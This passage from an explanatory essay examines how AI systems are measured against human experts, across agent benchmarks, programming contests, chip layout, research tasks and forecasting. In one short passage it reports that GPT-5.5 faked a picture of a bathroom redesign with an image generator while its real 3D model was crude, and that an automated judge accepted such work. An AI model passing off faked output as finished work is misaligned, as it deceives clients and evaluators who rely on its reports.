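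In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with harder tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More hours may not help a model that cannot produce a useful design at all.

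Anthropic also reports how many times faster its models can make a program that trains a small language model. This speed-up compares two versions of the program. Comparing the models with people requires timing engineers on the same program, and the result depends on how long the engineers are given, since they could keep improving it for weeks.

A whole company can also be compared with its own past. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. To attribute a speedup to AI, evaluators have to separate its effect from that of any growth in staff and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at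 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the researchers separated these effects.

### What ten attempts are worth

Running a model again is cheap, so developers often let it try a task many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is:

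1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Repeated attempts help the user only if there is a way to identify a successful one. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts can, given enough attempts, reach 90 per cent with a reliable checker, such as a complete set of software tests. If the user has to pick an attempt at random, the chance of success stays at 20 per cent.

Most checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones, and the system picks at random from the answers it accepts:

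| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 20% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 71% | 20% |

With the imperfect checker, the success rate never exceeds about 71 per cent no matter how many attempts the system makes, because the checker accepts wrong answers in proportion to right ones. Even code that passes every test may be unusable for other reasons.

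Repeated attempts by a real system are not independent either. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50 per cent. Ten independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success, but ten attempts by GPT-5 would produce one on only about 67 per cent of the tasks, because it would fail every attempt at the others.

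METR's horizons reflect how reliably a model succeeds in a single attempt, so they do not include the benefit of repeated attempts. In a March analysis, METR (2026) explains that each model typically attempts each task eight times and that METR marks every attempt separately. A developer who counted a task as done if any of the eight attempts succeeded would report a longer horizon for the same model.

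Extra attempts help people too. If four experts each succeed half the time and their failures are independent, at least one of them will succeed about 94 per cent of the time. Different people's failures are probably closer to independent than those of repeated runs of one model. An evaluator who compares a model's best of ten attempts with one person's only attempt is measuring the benefit of retries as well as the model's ability.

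Nobody can check a forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose one run of a model gives a coup a 0 per cent chance and another gives it 100 per cent. One of these forecasts will turn out to be perfect, but nobody can know which in time to use it. An evaluator who scored only the better run after the event would give the model a perfect score, even though the two forecasts together were useless.

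A forecaster can still average the runs, but the gain soon runs out because the runs share many mistakes. At the prices quoted for superforecasters and FutureSearch, one human forecast costs as much as thousands of AI forecasts. Most of those AI forecasts would add almost nothing, whereas an engineer with a good set of tests could benefit from every extra attempt. Extra attempts should help more with the parts of forecasting that can be checked in advance, such as a past base rate or the exact wording of a question.

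### Programming contests

Organisers of programming contests check solutions automatically and give every human entrant the same resources. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each university team had three people, one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 within the same five hours, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth.

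The teams and the system had the same time limit but very different amounts of labour and equipment. A team has 15 person-hours, and its members have to take turns at the keyboard. An AI system can work on all 12 problems at once and write many candidate solutions to each. OpenAI used two models to write solutions, and one of them chose which to submit. The company did not disclose how much computing power this took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system used the equivalent of a few computers or thousands.

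The result is impressive to a customer who has a hard programming problem and five hours to solve it, however much computing power the system used. It is much less informative about whether the system reasons more efficiently than students, or how much its win cost.

The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won the other prominent contest of 2025, the heuristic final of the Japanese programming site AtCoder, and OpenAI's system came second. Contestants had ten hours for a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer, so they could keep improving their programs until the end. The contest was a hard test for the system because winning meant beating the best individual in a strong field.

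The AtCoder ranking might also have been different with a time limit of one hour or one month, or if OpenAI had entered a system with more computing power. Luck mattered too, because there was only one problem and one winner. Models have improved so much since 2025 that neither contest shows who would win now.

### Clock time, labour hours and money

Equal clock time is the right standard when a deadline matters, as during a cyberattack or before an evacuation. But it doesn't account for how much work is done in parallel. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that many copies of an automated researcher could run at once, around the clock, for as long as computing power is available. A fair report of a time-matched test should therefore state how many copies ran and on what hardware.

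Counting labour hours adjusts for the size of a human team. Three people working five hours each count as 15 hours, whether they work together or in turn. But an hour of a model's running time has no natural equivalent in human labour, since the same model can run faster on better chips. Evaluators can instead count the human hours on both sides, including the time people spend instructing an agent and checking its work. This measure suits an employer who is short of staff, but it ignores the cost of computing power.

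Checking can take up much of the time that an agent saves. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review each solution to the problems from METR's software. If half of an agent's solutions are acceptable, the maintainers spend seven minutes reviewing for every one they can use. That saves them a lot of time on a problem that would have taken an hour to fix, but loses time on one they could have fixed in five minutes. For the five-minute problem, the agent would have to succeed more than 70 per cent of the time to save any labour. The real threshold is probably lower, because easy solutions are usually quicker to review.

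The costs of people, computers and checking can all be compared in money. Suppose a company has $100 to spend on a problem. An expert who charges $100 an hour has a 0.6 probability of solving it in one hour. An AI attempt costs $5 and has a 0.2 probability of success.

The same AI system can have different chances of success depending on how its attempts are checked. With free, reliable tests, the company can afford 20 AI attempts and has about a 99 per cent chance of success. If an expert has to check each attempt for $10, the company can afford only six, and the chance falls to 74 per cent. If nobody can check the attempts, the chance is 20 per cent, and the company should hire the expert.

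Prices change quickly and may not reflect costs. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62 per cent from September. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which suggests that agents are no longer a trivial expense compared with a salary. But OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers to run its own models, and its researchers use the agents alongside their own work, so the figure isn't the price of replacing a researcher. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, which would show whether companies are shifting money from people to machines.

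The price of one more attempt also leaves out most of the cost of creating the system. If a model cost $1 billion to develop, that adds $1 per task if it does a billion tasks, but $1,000 per task if it does only a million before a newer model replaces it. A buyer can usually ignore development costs, because the developer has already spent the money and the buyer pays only the current price, but a government deciding whether to fund its own model needs to include them.

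People and institutions have development costs too. An expert's hourly fee does not show what the expert's education cost, and the price of one more forecast from a weather centre leaves out the satellites, archive and decades of experience behind it. Evaluators should include the cost of building both sides or leave it out for both. It is unfair to a model to compare its full development cost with an expert's hourly fee, and unfair to a weather centre to compare its whole annual budget with the price of one AI forecast, especially if the model depends on the centre's data. A ministry considering closing a weather centre should also ask what it would cost to rebuild one.

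## Judging engineering work against what firms and teams deliver

A client who pays a firm for a program expects that it will work with the client's other software and that other people will be able to change it two years later. If the program loses customers' orders, the client can make the firm fix it or pay damages. Most benchmarks for AI agents leave this out, because the agent's job ends when the tests pass.

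Firms also meet requirements that nobody wrote down. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, gives an agent a problem description and then runs hidden tests on its solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one problem whose tests require a warning with exact wording. The problem description doesn't mention the warning, and the developers had settled its wording in a discussion that the agent couldn't see. An employee could have asked a colleague about it. OpenAI had professional developers screen the problems for such faults to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems.

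An agent that usually gets each part of a product right can still get the product wrong. Suppose a product has 20 parts and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all 20 will be right only about 36 per cent of the time. A firm finds the faults by assembling and testing the whole product, and a benchmark of separate tasks does not measure that work.

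### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the benchmark's tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by five AI models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 265 of the patches had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they could not run the projects' automatic checks and had to overlook missing tests.

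METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these, which suggests that reviewers often disagree about finished work. METR used this figure as the human baseline and divided the agents' approval rates by it, so a 34 per cent approval rate would become a score of 50. On this adjusted scale, the agents scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

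The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because those margins leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. The baseline rests on only 47 patches, so the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. An agent whose patches the maintainers approved 34 per cent of the time would score 62 if the human rate were 55 per cent, but 42 if it were 81 per cent.

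Maintainers rejected patches for failing to solve the problem, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. The first two are more serious because they mean the tests missed a fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

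Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR asked maintainers to review failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Overly strict tests therefore probably explain little of the gap in this sample.

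The result is good evidence that passing the tests is a weak guide to whether a project would accept the code. METR does not claim the result shows that people write better code than agents, and it would be poor evidence for that. Human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the accepted patches were the product of that process, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

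The changes were also small, with human patches altering about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR review of 18 harder tasks. The study is therefore weak evidence about large pieces of work. METR found weak signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but this difference in pace largely disappears when the analysis includes only the leading models of their time. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between approval and test scores may have changed since.

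### Two ways to judge a finished job

Maintainers judge one change at a time. Two newer benchmarks judge whole deliverables, such as a report, a floor plan or an advertisement.

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then read each request and ranked unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

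*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

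| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations; professionals graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which deliverable is better? | Is the AI's at least as good, and would a client accept it? |
| Best score in the original 2025 paper | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% |
| Latest result | GPT-5.2 at parity, Claude Opus 4.6 probably above it | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

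Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives the latest GDPval result, and *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the latest automation rate. In 2025 a reader could have concluded from GDPval that AI was about to match professionals, or from the automation-rate benchmark that it could do almost none of their work.

Most of this difference probably comes from the kind of work. Even in 2025, agents had some success on the freelance projects that involved sound editing, logos, reports and data collection. They did badly on projects where many files had to agree, such as several views of the same house. Project length does not explain the difference, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. For that reason,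 the center does not calculate a time horizon from these projects.

Grading also affects the score. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and disagreement moves a model's win rate towards 50 per cent. If a model's work is truly better on 20 per cent of tasks and graders pick the wrong deliverable one time in five, the model will win 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the comparisons. Counting ties in the model's favour raises its score further. If graders called 20 per cent of comparisons a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 60 per cent, not 50.

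A win rate also does not show how bad the failures are. A firm could lightly edit and use a deliverable that lost narrowly, but it would have to start again on one whose files will not open. The Remote Labor Index is closer to what a firm needs to know because it measures whether the work is good enough to hand over, but it counts a deliverable that needs ten minutes of correction as a complete failure.

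The index can understate how well AI compares with human freelancers. A second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first, so human performance should not be assumed to equal an automation rate of 100 per cent. If the two were equally good and the evaluators never called a tie, the second would beat the first only half the time. Ties would raise that figure, but probably not to 100 per cent, since METR's maintainers approved just 68 per cent of work that their own projects had already accepted. The freelancers also chose which past work to offer, and presumably left out their worst. Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent may therefore be much closer to an ordinary freelancer's score than it looks. Paying a second freelancer to do a sample of the projects would provide a direct comparison.

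Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This was less reassuring than it sounds, because almost every deliverable was a failure. If two evaluators each accepted 3 per cent of the deliverables at random, they would still agree about 94 per cent of the time:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.942

At an acceptance rate of 40 per cent, two evaluators judging at random would agree only 52 per cent of the time. The index now needs a new measurement of agreement, because evaluators face many more close decisions. They spend an average of 11 minutes on each, compared with more than an hour for GDPval. They also know which deliverable is the human reference, so any prejudice for or against AI could affect the result.

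The rise from 2.5 per cent reflects larger budgets and a changed scaffold as well as better models. When the index began, agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 15.8 per cent. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent that criticised the work like a demanding client until the first agent had fixed it. This is closer to how a firm works, and a fair way to find out what AI can do, but it means that the trend cannot show how much the models alone improved.

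In the November ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8, a difference of one project in 240 that could be due to chance. Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large for chance to explain.

Cheaper judges would make it possible to test more projects, but they are not yet good enough. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems were weak at doing.

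Neither benchmark includes extended work with a client or team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to go together with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch AI researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) came closer to workplace conditions by testing models on tasks their organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judging the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but this is not the share of tasks they finished, since a model could meet two-thirds of the criteria on every task without finishing any of them.

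### Google's chip layouts

The longest-running dispute over how an AI system compares with an expert engineering team is about the layout of computer chips. A modern chip contains millions of small circuits and some much larger blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. Engineers must decide where to put the macros. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer and more crowded, which can make the chip slower or larger, or increase its power use.

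In June 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. Their system, which Google later named AlphaChip, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes the method: the program divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. The reward comes when the layout is complete:

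reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

λ and γ set how much weight the formula gives to crowded wires and crowded circuits. The formula is a quick substitute for the chip's real speed and power use, which take much longer to calculate.

The *Nature* paper claimed that the method produced chip layouts in under six hours, compared with months for engineers, and that these layouts were as good as or better than people's on all the key measures. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included several of the same Google researchers, called this "superhuman performance".

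The human baseline was a set of layouts that Google's own engineers had produced for blocks of an earlier TPU, the company's AI chip. This is a much stronger baseline than a crowd worker's output, because the engineers were professionals and their layouts went into a real product. But engineers who have a chip to ship stop improving a block once it meets its targets. An AI layout that beats theirs shows that better layouts existed, but not necessarily that the engineers could not have found one. The comparison also covered only a handful of blocks from one company, whose secret designs outsiders could not inspect.

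Critics concentrated on the other comparators. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) recounts that a 2022 study inside Google, known as "Stronger Baselines", claimed that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing outperformed the *Nature* method. Simulated annealing is a technique from the 1980s that makes small random changes to a layout. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability

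e^(−Δ/T)

The "temperature" T falls during the search, so the program explores freely at first and accepts fewer worse solutions later. If such an old method does as well as the new system, the new system's win over the engineers may be due more to a weak baseline than to the system's own ability.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, from the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt parts of Google's software that were not public and tested the method on open designs. Kahng had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* in 2021, which he later retracted. His group found that simulated annealing, commercial software and human experts often did better than Google's method. They also found that Google's code took its initial positions for the small circuits from a commercial design tool, which the *Nature* paper had not disclosed. The code used these positions to group the circuits before placing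 any macros. If the positions contained useful information about a good layout, the commercial tool deserved part of the credit.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who has worked for the software company Synopsys, made similar objections in *The False Dawn*. He argued that the *Nature* paper compared its method with weak alternatives, withheld information needed to check the results, and did not show an improvement over existing commercial tools.

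Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had not tested the published method. AlphaChip is supposed to learn from earlier chips before it starts on a new one. According to the reply, the San Diego team skipped this step, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and relied on designs for older manufacturing processes. The three also denied that the commercial tool's starting positions explained AlphaChip's results, and pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU.

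The complaint about earlier learning is serious, because a test that omits a central part of a method cannot refute that method. But the complaint also weakens the original comparison for anyone outside Google, since a company without a store of past designs would have to rely on the version the critics tested or on what Google had learned from its own chips.

Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it useful. It is weaker evidence that the method is superhuman, because engineers can use its layout where it helps and another where it doesn't. Their results would then improve even if their own layouts were better than AlphaChip's on half the blocks. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since the Google researchers are defending their own invention and Synopsys sells competing tools.

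Later research gives the sceptics some support. In *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that methods of this type train slowly, adapt poorly to new designs and cannot guarantee good final speed, power and area. They propose using reinforcement learning to adjust an existing layout instead. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* treats expert-level results as a goal not yet reached, five years after the first claims that AI had surpassed people. Both research teams are promoting alternatives, so they have a reason to stress the older method's weaknesses.

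Researchers still dispute whether AlphaChip beats good conventional software given the same computing power, how much it gains from training on earlier chips, and how much the starting positions help. A direct contest could settle this. An independent organiser would choose several dozen modern blocks that no contestant had seen, and run the contest once with the same starting positions for everyone and once without them. Google would run AlphaChip with its full preparation. Specialists in annealing and commercial tools would run theirs with the same computing power, and a team of engineers would work with its usual software and time. A neutral group would complete every layout with the same tools and measure its speed, power and area, rather than score it by the formula AlphaChip learned to optimise.

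No published test from either side meets all these conditions. Google would have to release sensitive designs or accept someone else's, and the licences of commercial design tools often restrict what users may publish about the tools' performance. A team of engineers would also need years to lay out several dozen blocks at the pace the *Nature* paper describes, so the organiser might have to settle for human layouts of only a few.

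### Research questions without an answer key

Chip designers agree on what to measure, but research has no agreed measure because the hard part is often deciding which experiment would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

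The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

Using unpublished work was a clever choice because the agents could not have read the answers. The original authors also understood the questions better than almost any outside reviewer. But they knew which report came from an agent, and after months on their own approach they may have been unsympathetic to a different one. Their own papers had not yet passed peer review either, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions.

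Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The study also lacked a comparison group of other researchers given six days with the same question. They might have failed too, since six days is very little time for a research project. A stronger study would include such a group and not tell the graders which reports people wrote. This study mainly shows that success at research engineering, which RE-Bench and similar benchmarks measure, does not necessarily carry over to research.

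### Faster coding and faster delivery

A firm can have excellent coding agents and still deliver its products only slightly sooner. If coding takes up a share f of the time from order to delivery and becomes s times faster, delivery becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding is 30 per cent of delivery time and becomes ten times faster. Coding now takes 3 per cent of the original delivery time, and the remaining work still takes 70 per cent. The total is 73 per cent, so delivery is 1.37 times faster.

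| Speed-up in coding | Delivery if coding is 30% of the time | Delivery if coding is 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times faster | 1.43 times faster |
| 10 times | 1.37 times faster | 2.17 times faster |
| Unlimited | 1.43 times faster | 2.5 times faster |

The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but faster coding can slow them down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with code by people. If review originally took 20 per cent of delivery time and now takes 50 per cent longer, the speed-up in the example falls from 1.37 to 1.20.

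A firm with many projects faces a stricter limit, because if its reviewers are already fully occupied, faster coding only lengthens the review queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set them a "2x" target. As AI came to write about 90 per cent of proposed changes, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes bypass human review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

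The number of changes with no human reviewer rose about ninefold, more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, 11 had no human reviewer. Later there were 310 changes for every original 100, and 32 per cent of them, or about 99, had no human reviewer.

The number of changes that developers later had to undo rose 1.4-fold per developer, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all changes, so the share they undid fell. This is encouraging, but it counts only the faults that somebody noticed. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to surface, and there may be nobody on staff who understands the code well enough to fix them quickly.

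In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both commits (saved changes to code) and software releases by more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent.

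Some of this gap may come from how Demirer and colleagues counted output. An agent may save its work in smaller steps than a person does, which produces more commits from the same amount of code. Releases can also lag, since a project that began this year may not ship until next year. But they also found that human work was a bottleneck in production, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, and at high values a firm can swap them freely.

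The standard formula for production with an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (w × AI⁻³ + (1 − w) × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

where w is the weight of the AI's part of the work. If both parts have equal weight and start at 1, raising the AI's part by 180 per cent, to 2.8, increases output by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would increase it by only 26 per cent, unless people did more too or the firm changed how it divides the work. The equal weights are only an example, but the result is close to the 30 per cent rise in releases.

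More releases do not necessarily mean that people use software more. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total usage. Some of the new apps may be valuable to a few people, or may replace worse ones without adding to the time anyone spends on a phone. But a company would not consider its output doubled if it released twice as much software and gained no customers.

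## From a benchmark result to a claim of superhuman performance

Definitions of "superhuman" and "superintelligence" range from outperforming every skilled individual to outperforming everyone on Earth combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. He also describes a collective form, in which many smaller minds together far outperform any existing cognitive system. Bostrom regards firms, academic communities and countries as collective intelligences, so a collective superintelligence would have to outperform both them and every individual.

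In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Only a system that outperforms everyone counts as "superhuman". Narrow and general systems are rated separately, so a chess program can be superhuman even if it can do nothing else.

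Evaluators cannot establish that top level by testing a sample. If a system beats all n people in a random sample, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of the population would beat it. Beating 300 skilled adults therefore places the system above the 99th percentile, and it would have to beat about 3,000 to be placed above the 99.9th. Chess avoids the problem because its ratings identify the few players worth testing, but most professions have no such ranking.

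The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This requires less skill than Morris and colleagues' superhuman level, but great breadth. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, engineers and accountants would not meet this definition if its editing was mediocre.

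Other definitions require AI to outperform "all humans", which could mean each person separately or everyone together. Elon Musk distinguished the two in March 2024, when he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. OpenAI's scale of progress, which Bloomberg reported that summer, ends with AI that can do the work of an organisation.

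Bostrom's word "greatly" is also a problem because people may already be close to the limit in some fields. Suppose superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.08 on a set of questions (lower is better), and someone who knew every event's true probability would expect to score 0.07. No forecaster could then expect to beat the superforecasters by more than 0.01. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, think people are already close to the limit in forecasting. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the best way to test their view is to see whether AI scores keep improving after passing those of the best teams.

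### Whether institutions are the right standard

Some writers think that an AI system proves little by outperforming individuals, because companies and governments have done so for centuries. The novelist Charles Stross has described companies as a slow, old form of AI. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, so an AI system that outperformed each engineer individually might still be much less capable than Boeing. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, so an organisation is a more natural comparison than a person. For anyone worried about AI gaining power, the relevant comparison is with the armies, banks and governments that would oppose it.

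In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an Arbital essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the point about Boeing but denies that it generalises. He argues that companies are strongly superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel, and that on other tasks they do little better than their best member. A company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player in 2010, but would probably still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a similar argument in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015). On this view, adding people to a group gives it more hours of thought but does not raise the quality of its thinking to that of a smarter mind.

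If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 people is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Hiring a hundred times as many people therefore raises the expected ability of the best one by only about one standard deviation, and no organization can hire someone more able than the best person alive.

The Go example can also support the other side. Google DeepMind, a company, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 by building a program. When nobody can solve a problem directly, institutions often solve it by developing tools or by breaking it into steps that ordinary specialists can manage. Yudkowsky could reply that DeepMind won by building a better player, which is his point about quality. The example still shows that what an institution can do depends heavily on how much time it has.

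Researchers could test the disagreement by varying the number of members in an organisation while holding their quality constant. They would give the same problems to one run of a strong AI model and to increasingly large organisations of copies of a weaker one, with managers, reviewers and plenty of time. Some problems would divide easily into parts, and others would depend on a single idea. If large organisations of weak copies caught up with the strong model on both kinds, size could substitute for quality, and institutions would be a good standard for superintelligence. If they stopped improving on the single-idea problems while still well behind, Yudkowsky and Alexander would be right.

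Copies of one model share more of their mistakes than people do, so the test should also be run with people. For example, a team of grandmasters without computers could spend a day on each move against a chess program that spends a few seconds. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, adding more grandmasters would soon stop helping.

This dispute is mainly about what counts as "superintelligence". Whichever side is right, a government deciding whether to close its weather centre still has to compare the AI system with the centre.

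### The "superhuman" forecasting bot of 2024

The political forecaster Nate Silver told an interviewer that AI would take 15 or 20 years to become superhuman at forecasting. On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced that it had built such a system, called FiveThirtyNine, a play on FiveThirtyEight, the website Silver founded. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot did better than experienced forecasters and about as well as crowds of them.

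FiveThirtyNine was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search tool and a carefully written prompt. It searched for news and opinion articles, summarised the facts, and weighed reasons for and against the event. It then corrected for the negativity and sensationalism of news, gave a tentative probability, and checked it before giving a final one.

Phan and colleagues ran the bot on 177 past events from Metaculus and reported an accuracy of 87.7 per cent, against 87.0 per cent for the Metaculus crowd. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman too. That inference is reasonable if "superhuman" means better than nearly any individual, since a crowd's combined forecast usually beats most of its members. They said they meant "around crowd level in accuracy" and did not claim that the bot was better in every respect. The claim therefore depended on whether the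 bot had matched the crowd.

The accuracy figures were weak evidence of that. The announcement did not define accuracy. If it meant the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent, the bot's lead of 0.7 points was about one question in 177. A commenter guessed that it meant the average probability given to the actual outcome, but that measure rewards exaggeration. For events with an 80 per cent chance, an honest forecaster would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while someone who claimed to be certain they would happen would average 0.80.

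The bot did slightly worse than the crowd on the Brier score, which does not reward exaggeration. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, the bot overtook the crowd only after its probabilities were rescaled.

More serious problems emerged within days. Phan and colleagues had relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later news from the bot. One of their example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's version on the forum LessWrong, searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with the filter set to October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code also checked when pages had last changed, but doubted that this check was reliable.

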